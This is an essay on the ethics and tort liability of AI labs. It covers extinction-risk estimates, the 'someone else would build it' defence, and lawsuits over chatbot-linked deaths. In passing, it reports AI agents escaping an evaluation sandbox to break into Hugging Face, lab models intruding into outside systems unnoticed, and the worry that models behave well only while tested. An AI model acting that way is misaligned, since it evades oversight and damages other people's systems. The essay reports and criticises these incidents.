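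The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes this side in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, part of a dispute over whether lab employees should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). One of his headings is "Building a Thing That Might Kill Everyone is Deontologically Evil", meaning wrong in itself, regardless of the results. But he also writes that anyone who continues needs "a damn good reason", so in practice his position seems to impose a heavy burden of proof rather than an absolute ban.

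### Häggström's argument about risking everything

Häggström begins with a family in a taxi whose driver offers to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with Altman's decision in August 2025 about whether to release GPT-5. Nobody knew the probability of disaster, the stakes were far greater, and Altman had asked hardly anyone's permission. Häggström thinks each difference calls for more restraint than the taxi driver owed. But the possible benefit is also greater, something like a cure for cancer rather than five saved minutes, so the stakes are less one-sided than he suggests.

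The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the greatest risk to humanity from AI that a person would accept. He set his own at 2%, because other things also threaten humanity and AI might help against them. Häggström does not state his own limit, but warns against applying any such limit to each model separately. If every release is allowed a 2% risk, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after a few dozen releases. This assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful, since a method that keeps one model safe would probably work on the next few as well.

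Häggström guesses that the present danger is well into double-digit percentages. His conclusion does not need that guess, because he holds that developers must show in advance that the risk is small, and he argues that their tests cannot show it:

- No finite number of tests can cover every situation that a model will meet once people are using it.
- A model clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to behave well while it is under test.
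- Testing a dangerous model already exposes the testers to it.

He concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful models without meaningful guarantees. Eleven months later, the Hugging Face incident supported his worry about testing, because the agents got out during an evaluation.

OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and stronger models without a global catastrophe, but that does not refute Häggström, who had compared such releases to the first atomic test in 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A report found this very unlikely but recommended more work. The people who set off the bomb did not know, as physicists do now, that it was impossible.

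A more serious problem is how much proof of safety to demand. Nobody can guarantee the safety of an invention that does not exist yet, so requiring a guarantee would amount to a ban. Häggström would probably not mind a ban in this case. He could add that very few inventions could kill everyone, so a standard that would be absurd for a new drug may be reasonable for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

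### What company leaders have said about the risk

Amodei gave the best-known estimate of the risk, which Häggström reports as 10 to 25%, in a 2023 interview on *The Logan Bartlett Show*. In interviews that year, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter on extinction risk from AI in May 2023. Truthdig attributes an estimate of 20% to Elon Musk and reports only that Hassabis considers the risk "definitely non-zero".

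In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to give AI the aims its makers want), replied on X that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger personally puts the chance of human extinction from AI in the next ten years above 10%, which is the most explicit recent figure. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

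These numbers are hard to compare because Hubinger specified the death of every human within ten years, while other speakers often don't specify the period or exactly what would go wrong.

Amodei now objects to treating the risk as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China.

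Amodei is surely right that the odds are not fixed, but this makes his company more responsible. If a developer, unlike a gambler rolling dice, could lower the risk by going slower, then it is choosing some of the risk that remains.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei would like a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) replies that anyone on track to destroy the world must take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

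### How awareness turns bad luck into recklessness

If a car's brakes fail without warning and it hits a cyclist, the driver has had bad luck. If a mechanic had told the driver that morning that the brakes were about to fail, the decision to drive was reckless, even though the crash is no worse for the cyclist. Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason.

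An executive who has published a 10% estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction cannot later claim to have been unaware of the risk. But a general fear of extinction is very different from awareness of the specific harm that occurs. For example, someone who worries about superintelligence in 2030 may not have foreseen that AI agents would break into Hugging Face in 2026.

Some warnings are much more specific. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If Anthropic's own agents did this in 2027, its lawyers could hardly call it unforeseeable. They would have to argue that the company had a good enough reason to run the risk and had taken proper precautions. (Prosecutors in ordinary homicide cases face further hurdles.)

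Using such statements as evidence rewards executives for keeping quiet. Amodei complains in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claims that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. A fair court would therefore look at internal messages and at what each company did about the danger, and would not treat the most candid executive as the guiltiest.

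Resilience's *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026) compares AI executives to drunk drivers because the executives endanger other people's lives for profit, and it calls for severe consequences if they "mess up". The comparison is better than the one with Nuremberg, but it supports a different remedy. Drunk driving is a crime even when nobody is hurt, because legislators decided in advance how much alcohol is too much. They could also set limits for AI developers, so a court could act without waiting for a disaster or stretching the law on atrocities.

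### Doubts about the numbers and about the Nazi comparison

No data justify the precision of the estimates, but that does not make the risk small or change what the executives believe. Many people consider the estimates worthless. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one, so a figure such as 10% suggests expertise that does not exist. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise argues that no data support the estimates. The executives' beliefs would matter even if there were no risk, just as someone who pulls the trigger of an empty gun, thinking it is loaded, shows contempt for the person in front of it while endangering nobody.

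Others distrust the motives behind the warnings. Huamani reports that sceptics see the warnings as a way to make the products look all-powerful, which Coxon denies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks they draw attention away from data centres and AI weapons. If so, a trial about extinction would also distract from the ordinary harms, which are the ones plaintiffs can prove today.

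The computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent. That view has become harder to defend since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, though skill at mathematics does not show that a model would try to harm anyone. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport still calls the companies reckless. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and few safety checks that runs for days without supervision, and that the labs could give it up and lose almost nothing. He probably underestimates how much they would lose, because customers increasingly want agents that can work alone for long periods. But if he is even partly right, the promise of cured diseases cannot justify that risk.

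The comparison with Nazi crimes attracts separate objections. An online essay, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the AI industry, called for critics to label people evil when they do evil things. One reader replied that it was right to condemn the work but wrong to condemn individuals this way. Elmore's comparison with Adolf Eichmann goes further and is harder to defend. Eichmann organised the transport of millions of real people to their deaths and often did more than his superiors asked, so he is a poor example of someone who merely obeyed and a worse one of someone who imposed a risk on others. An engineer who might have had no good answer to the taxi driver will probably stop listening if she is told that she resembles Eichmann.

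## Whether "someone else would build it" excuses a developer

An engineer can agree that AI labs impose a serious risk on everybody and still work at one because she expects somebody less careful to do the job if she doesn't. In the modest version of this counterfactual defence, she argues that her work does no harm because the same thing would happen without her. In the ambitious version, she argues that her work does good because it would happen in a worse way without her. Weizsäcker made a similar argument at Nuremberg, but he was helping with murders that were already under way, whereas building AI creates a risk of harm that may never happen.

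### The argument in steps

AI companies mostly use the ambitious version. Anthropic's is in a document about how it wants its Claude models to behave. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, concede that the company is building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They call this "a calculated bet": if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less. Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

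1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. A catastrophe is less likely if a careful developer leads than if a careless one does.
3. This company is more careful than the developers who would otherwise lead.
4. By taking part, it makes a careful leader more likely, or gets other developers to behave better.
5. Taking part does not add more danger, for instance by speeding up the race, than it removes.
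6. It is permissible to do something dangerous if that lowers the danger overall.

Askell and Carlsmith also write that Anthropic takes "full responsibility" for its actions, so the company is claiming to be justified rather than asking to be excused.

The fourth premise matters most to people who expect the race to have a single winner. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke explains that many researchers expect the first lab with self-improving AI to pull so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. On that view, someone who could build a safe system might even be obliged to try to build it first.

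An employee's version is shorter:

1. The company will carry on whether or not I work there.
2. If I turn the job down, somebody who cares less about safety will take it.
3. My work will reduce the danger by more than it adds.
4. It is permissible to take part in something dangerous on those terms.

A safety researcher could think the world would be better off without her employer and still believe her own work helps, just as a doctor can do good in a prison that should not exist.

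### A worked example

Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab are competing. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab leads and 20% if the careless one does. The careful lab has a 40% chance of leading, so the overall risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

A talented recruit would raise the careful lab's chance of leading by 1 percentage point, to 41%. Because the labs' risks differ by 10 percentage points, this would cut the overall risk by 0.1 points. But the recruit's work may also speed up the race and leave both labs less time to make their systems safe.

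| What the recruit does | Change from who leads | Change from a faster race | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away | None | None | 16% |
| Joins and speeds up the race a little | −0.1 points | +0.05 points | 15.95% |
| Joins and speeds up the race more | −0.1 points | +0.2 points | 16.1% |

Joining helps in the second row and does harm in the third. The effects on the risk of catastrophe differ by only 0.15 percentage points, which nobody could measure. But if a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the recruit in the second row prevents 4 million expected deaths and the one in the third row causes 8 million. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) counts ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral arithmetic, because a tiny chance of killing very many people can matter more than a large chance of killing one.

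The answer also depends on how much safer the careful lab is. If its risk is 18% rather than 10%, the recruit's extra point lowers the overall risk by only 0.02 points, and joining does harm even in the second row.

The recruit's effect also depends on who would have been hired instead. Suppose the runner-up would have raised the careful lab's chances by 0.9 points and sped up the race just as much as the recruit would. Hiring the recruit then cuts the risk by only 0.01 points. Being replaceable reduces both the harm and the good that a recruit does, so anyone who uses it to discount the harm must, to be consistent, discount the good as well.

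### When every recruit reasons alike

Suppose 20 people do this calculation, and each would add 0.05 points to the risk by speeding up the race. If they all join the careful lab and each adds a point to its chances of leading, together they cut the risk from 16% to 15%. But people disagree about which lab is the careful one. If ten join each lab, all convinced that theirs is more careful, their effects on who leads cancel out. All 20 still speed up the race, so the risk rises to 17%, even though each of them expected to lower it.

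Ten of them were right, since each recruit at the careful lab cut the risk by 0.05 points compared with staying away. Each recruit at the other lab added 0.15 points. They had all done the same sum with the same confidence, so none of them could tell from it which group they were in.

Something like this has happened with whole companies. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Each new lab promised to be more careful than the last, but it also added to the competition.

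Even at a careful lab, too many people can act on this argument. The first 20 recruits may each add a percentage point to the lab's chances of leading, but the hundredth may add only a fifth of a point, lowering the risk by only 0.02 points, while speeding up the race as much as the first did. That recruit does harm by relying on an argument that was sound for earlier ones. In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggests that like-minded people could leave such choices to chance, with the odds set so that roughly the right number of them act, but no lab recruits this way.

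In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, considers a related worry that each company should perhaps follow the policy it wants all of them to follow, which would be to stop. He answers that some competitors intend to continue whatever anyone else does, so one company's stopping would not make them stop. That is a fair answer about companies, but it works less well for recruits. People who take lab jobs because they worry about safety tend to read the same essays and weigh the same considerations, so each can expect many of the others to decide as she does.

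### Whether powerful AI is coming regardless

The first premise, that someone else would build it, is true of any single company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers would carry on. But if all the developers stopped, nobody else could build it soon. And if every company keeps going because it expects the others to, together they make that prediction come true.

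Governments could also make the premise false. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that independent testers examine the most powerful models and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft. He adds that stricter measures may become necessary soon. Someone who thinks governments can do this should not treat the arrival of powerful AI as inevitable. Amodei could reply that the US government can't block a Chinese model. That is true, so the premise probably holds until the two countries reach an agreement, and a developer who relies on the premise has a strong reason to push for one.

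The third and fifth premises concern the company's own conduct, and the evidence for them is mixed. Anthropic publishes more about its failures than most labs, but its models entered outside organisations' systems during tests and it noticed only months later. Given this record, Anthropic is not obviously only half as dangerous as its rivals.

In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that the company will let outside evaluators in but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. He also takes it to show that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to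 lose to its rivals if it fails. This is one commentator's interpretation, and Anthropic has at least promised its 14-day wait after training a model. But if the interpretation is roughly right, the company is speeding up AI development considerably, even though it is also taking precautions.

### Philosophers on doing what others would do anyway

The sixth premise is a moral claim, so it would be open to dispute even if all the factual premises held. Philosophers were arguing about it long before AI labs existed.

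In his half of the book with Smart, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. When George says he opposes such research, the colleague answers that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will push the research along faster. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* quotes Williams as concluding that, according to utilitarianism, George should accept the job.

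Williams doubted that this was the right answer. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (Pomona College, 2021) sets out his two objections. The first is that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own actions. The second is that it threatens George's integrity, because it treats his deepest commitment as just another preference, which other preferences can outweigh.

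The example shows that George may have a reason to refuse the job that doesn't depend on the results of refusing. A chemist who sees nothing wrong with the research could do it without betraying any commitment, so the example doesn't show that everyone who takes such a job acts wrongly. It therefore applies best to AI lab employees who, like George, think nobody should be doing the work.

Glover (1975) observed that most people don't take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that it is hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their results. In his best-known example, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells, bandits raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's 100-bean lunch. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers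 go just as hungry as before.

Glover's answer was a principle of divisibility: if it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm. This answers an engineer who thinks her contribution is too small to matter, but it doesn't help much against one who thinks she is replaceable. If another bandit is waiting outside the village to take his place, a bandit who goes home doesn't reduce the number of beans stolen.

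Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) adds the objection that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it changes nothing for anyone else. Some researchers turn down lab salaries because they want the AI race to slow down. Someone who takes a lab job because the race will continue anyway leaves them to make that sacrifice alone.

Parfit thought that we must also consider what people do together. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each say that the others would have built dangerous AI, they are like the two gunmen. But this comparison only applies to a company that claims to make no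 difference. A careful lab claims to make things better, and the comparison doesn't apply to it if its withdrawal would put everybody in more danger.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), focuses more on the decision to take part. One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which thousands of Allied airmen took part and no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. He holds that people who intentionally join in what a group does are accountable for it, whatever difference they made. Similarly, criminal law doesn't acquit a getaway driver on the ground that the gang could have found another. On this view, an engineer who knowingly helps a lab build superintelligence is accountable for the result, even if a hundred other people wanted her job. But her accountability for the result doesn't settle whether she was wrong to join.

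A person with a strict moral constraint against endangering others will reject the sixth premise. If two gangs are planning to burn down a house with a family inside, nobody may start a third gang, even one slightly more likely to leave the back door unlocked. A defender of the careful lab would prefer to compare its work to risky medicine. That comparison fits better if other developers are going to endanger humanity anyway, but humanity, the patient in this case, still hasn't consented.

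### Rules or case-by-case estimates

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) that people in his old position should not simply pick the action that seems to have the best results. Their picture of the world may be wrong, and colleagues may sway or mislead them. He cites the Manhattan Project as a warning. Physicists joined it to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first, but Germany turned out not to be close, and the United States used the bomb on Japan. There were plausible arguments that joining the project and dropping the bomb would each prevent something worse.

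He would rather follow rules that limit the damage when the person following them is mistaken. By racing he means doing something that would otherwise be bad because it is better for the world if you win than if a competitor does. In short form, his eight principles are:

1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority you can for a risky decision, and involve people who have no stake in it.
2. Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
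3. When racing, write down what would make you stop, and plan how to do it.
4. Keep checking how close your competitors really are.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for a competitor to win against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously attempt alternatives, including negotiations that you expect to fail.
7. Do not give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles.

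Saunders suggests that under the second principle, benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, but benefits ten times as large might be. The recruit who removes 0.1 points of risk and adds 0.05 does twice as much good as harm. By his standard she should stay away, even though joining would reduce risk by 0.05 points on net.

Saunders began thinking about these principles while OpenAI was drafting its rules for dangerous models. The first draft did not cover whether the company would release a model it knew was in the most dangerous category, and a senior executive asked whether the company might want to. Saunders and several others objected. OpenAI then committed not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk, though the chief executive would still decide whether it had done so.

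A serious consequentialist reply is that, if the recruit's figures are right, her refusal leads to 4 million more expected deaths, and following a good rule doesn't help the people who die. Smart thought that rules were useful when people had no time to calculate or were likely to be biased, but that obeying a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good was a kind of rule worship.

Saunders cares about results too, so the disagreement is largely about how far people can trust their own estimates. In the worked example, suppose that all recruits expect to cut the risk by 0.05 points, but a share *x* of them have chosen the wrong lab and will actually add 0.15 points. The average effect of joining is then −0.05(1 − *x*) + 0.15*x*, which is zero when *x* is 25%. A rule against joining therefore leads to more deaths if fewer than a quarter of recruits are mistaken, but saves lives if more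 than a quarter are, even if most of the people who obey it would have done some good.

People deciding whether to accept a well-paid, prestigious and interesting job are likely to make a lot of mistakes. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares in a company whose dangers he might have to judge. He replied that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, and to reconsider later. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the value of the company's shares hardly affected their decisions, and that colleagues and status were stronger pressures. A third person pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them.

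These are anecdotes, and critics of the labs also have friends who all agree with them. But critics don't usually stand to make a fortune by being wrong. Every recruit has a financial incentive to reach the same answer, so their errors will not average out.

### Arguments about taking the job

In *Debate*, Ben Pace and Lawrence Chan looked for the best arguments on both sides of whether it is ethical to work for a company that advances AI's abilities. They assigned the sides at random, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion, and both assumed that the companies risk human extinction or a permanent takeover.

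Pace had to defend taking the job and gave four reasons. A recruit might have a concrete way to prevent disaster. Some Manhattan Project engineers, for example, had ways to make the bomb safer to handle. She might limit the damage from inside, and resign publicly if the company did something unusually bad. She might use a senior post to tell the public how dangerous the work is. Or she might simply keep some power in the hands of people who oppose the project. Pace doubted this last reason when extinction was at stake, because if everybody followed it, a project's opponents could make up half its staff.

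Chan replied that the average employee does harm, that money and social pressure keep people from thinking clearly, and that safety work at a lab tends to become whatever helps the product. He guessed that of the thousands who had joined labs citing safety, perhaps fewer than ten matched any of Pace's descriptions. If that is even roughly right, the share of mistaken recruits is far above a quarter. But he was guessing, and he was arguing the side he had been assigned.

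Pace and Chan agreed that joining a lab could be right in principle but seldom was in practice. Pace thought recruits could protect themselves by publishing their red lines in advance and choosing three outsiders, any two of whom could make them quit. Chan doubted that many recruits would agree to this, or that a lab would hire those who did, but he thought it was worth testing. He believed people could do plenty of useful safety work outside the labs, while Pace suspected that most employees had no better way to help and should simply go home.

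One reader complained that both had left out the most important argument, which is that a less careful group will take the lead if safety-minded people refuse to help the most careful one. The reader and Saunders also drew opposite lessons from the Manhattan Project. The reader argued that joining was reasonable because the physicists could not have known that Germany was so far behind. That seems right about the decision to join, but it doesn't justify staying after the evidence changed, which is why Saunders wants an exit plan and up-to-date information about competitors.

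Carlsmith gives the fullest defence by someone who took a job at an AI developer. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to help design Claude's character. His essay concedes almost all of the critics' points. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He thinks that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence and that the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk. The only viable reason for trying to build it, in his view, is that someone else may do it instead. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try, including Anthropic.

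He joined anyway because labs can do things outsiders can't, such as studying the most powerful models and publishing what they find, or supporting regulation with an insider's authority, and he expects Anthropic to do more of this than most labs. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that the comparison also depends on what its staff would be doing instead. He is wary of any hope that depends on the company sacrificing much of its commercial success. He thinks some people's work there, such as Evan Hubinger's, would be right even if Anthropic did more harm than good.

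Someone can consistently believe that nobody should build superintelligence and that, while companies are building it, somebody should work on how it behaves. So a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum was too harsh in thinking that Carlsmith had written a complete case for refusing the job and then taken it. In the worked example, Carlsmith's job is more to lower the careful lab's 10% risk than to help it lead. If he could lower that risk to 9.9%, and the lab had a 40% chance of leading, the overall risk would fall by 0.04 percentage points. He would do good as long as his work added less risk than that by speeding up the race.

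But a better-behaved Claude is also a better product, so his work may also speed up AI development somewhat. His view of Anthropic's overall effect rests mostly on judgement, and he admits he is less sure of it than he would like. The defence is more plausible for someone in his kind of job than for an engineer whose main task is to make the next model more powerful.

The online plea to stigmatise AI workers makes no such distinction and explicitly includes people who work on safety at the labs. It argues that a decade of friendly persuasion has failed, that the companies pay people enough to ignore their qualms, and that communities have always used shame to restrain those who do harm. It adds that employees could redeem themselves by leaving and telling the public what they had seen.

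Stigma could weaken the counterfactual defence, because "someone else will take the job" is true only while plenty of qualified people want it. If shame reduced their number, each refusal would matter more. But shame works best on people with scruples, so it might drive them away first and leave the labs to those who don't care what anyone thinks, which would support the defence.

Opponents of the plea also objected that calling people evil ends the conversation with those who might have changed their minds, and that many lab employees don't believe their work is so dangerous. An employee who sincerely disagrees is not knowingly risking other people's lives, but she may still be negligent if she has never looked into the danger, especially when her own chief executive publishes warnings about it.

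## How a claim for damages against an AI company works

Judges hearing a claim for damages decide whether the company harmed the person suing, and whether the law makes it pay for that kind of harm. The company's reasons for building AI seldom matter. These claims fall under tort law, which covers most civil wrongs apart from broken contracts and varies by US state. A victim can bring three main kinds of claim. Negligence makes a company pay if it failed to take reasonable care. Product liability makes it pay if it sold a defective product. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities makes it pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* finds that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

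### Proving negligence

A plaintiff who alleges negligence has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is a loss the law compensates. Hugging Face would have to prove all four if it sued OpenAI for negligence over the break-in of July 2026.

Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, even strangers with whom they have no contract, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment through a flaw and damages machines around the world. In the paper's view, the developer could be liable. The case is very similar to what happened two years later, so OpenAI could hardly argue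 that nobody had imagined such an accident.

But the duty is much narrower when the only loss is money. Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly the cost of investigating the break-in, replacing credentials and repairing systems. The ordinary duty would apply if a judge saw this as damage to the company's computers, but if the judge saw it as purely financial loss, the claim might fail for lack of a duty, however careless OpenAI had been. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. Hugging Face would need a slightly wider rule, because OpenAI was testing its agents and had not released them.

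### The Hand formula

The usual way to think about breach comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept somebody on board. He compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

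*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a safety test costs $50 million and would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss. The test avoids an expected loss of 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million, so a developer who skips it is negligent. If the test would catch only half of such failures, it would avoid $50 million of expected loss, exactly what it costs, and the developer could reasonably skip it. The loss in the formula includes everyone's losses, even strangers', not just what the developer expects to pay.

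The formula shows what the lawyers would argue about, even though jurors rarely do the calculation and nobody knows the true value of *P* for a new kind of AI accident. Hugging Face would argue that OpenAI should have run its monitoring software on these tests, since doing so would probably have cost little. OpenAI could reply that the July version of the software might have missed the problem, and that the company had tested the sandbox.

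OpenAI could also argue that the rest of the industry did no better, since Anthropic had missed its own agents' intrusions for months. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, so this comparison would help OpenAI, but it would not decide the case. In 1932 Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not having working radios to hear storm warnings, although hardly any tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

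Proving breach is expensive for a plaintiff who has to search a lab's records for evidence. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model plainly malfunctions, such as by doing something that resembles a crime, a jury should be free to infer carelessness from that alone. Similarly, the law professor Anat Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining its software. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could get its case to a jury just by showing that OpenAI's agents had broken in.

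At present the best evidence is what OpenAI published about itself. A company that investigates a danger thoroughly and records its findings gives future plaintiffs evidence to use against it, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating. Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious defect of liability in general, because the public depends on the labs to discover these dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and record risks, and could count this as evidence of care.

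### From breach to payment

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it was of a foreseeable kind. Hugging Face could do this more easily than most plaintiffs, because the logs link the attack to OpenAI's agents and no outside criminal intervened. It would still have to show that better monitoring would have stopped the agents. OpenAI could answer that its staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so another alert might have changed nothing. Its lawyers would probably be reluctant to make that argument to a jury.

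A California law passed in 2025, which Ramakrishnan cites, bars defendants from using the defense that the AI acted autonomously. OpenAI could still deny that it was careless, or argue that weaknesses in Hugging Face's security contributed to the damage, which would reduce the award in most states. Hugging Face would also have to prove how much it lost.

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and that the rest can take years or even decades. For most victims, then, the value of the law is the amount a defendant will pay to avoid a trial.

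### Product liability and the death suits

A victim can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without showing exactly who was careless. Depending on the state, a design may be defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. The second test is close to the Hand formula. A product can also be defective because the maker failed to warn about a danger.

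Judges must first decide whether an AI model is a product. They have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a Minnesota law journal article, and Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly settled the question. The answer would hardly matter for Hugging Face, because product liability does not usually cover harm from a company's internal use of its technology. OpenAI was running the models on its own systems and had not sold them to anybody.

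Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have sued for damages. In the first such case to produce a major ruling, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI's companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025, including one for wrongful death. She also kept Google in the case because Garcia had alleged that it gave significant help while knowing of the dangers. According to Tech Justice Law, a group that represented Garcia, the company's two founders also had to remain in the case because of their personal involvement in the product. The defendants agreed to settle this case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had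 caused the death.

The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, filed by his parents, begins with strict product liability claims over ChatGPT's design and a failure to warn, then adds negligence claims on the same two grounds. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that it directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if both statements are true, the design could still have contributed to his death. A jury would have to decide what a differently designed chatbot would have said and whether that would have changed the outcome.

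In February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped twelve suits, including the Raines', under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and paused them until a judge was assigned to handle them together. The name does not mean that the court has decided ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Five of the eight cases described in the request to group the suits involve deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lawyers expect new suits to join the group, including one that Tech Justice Law (2026) filed in October over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib.

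Foreseeability is harder to prove when a user hurts somebody else. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a mentally ill man in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause the federal case. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that what OpenAI knew about the risk of suicide might differ from what it knew about the risk of violence towards others. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

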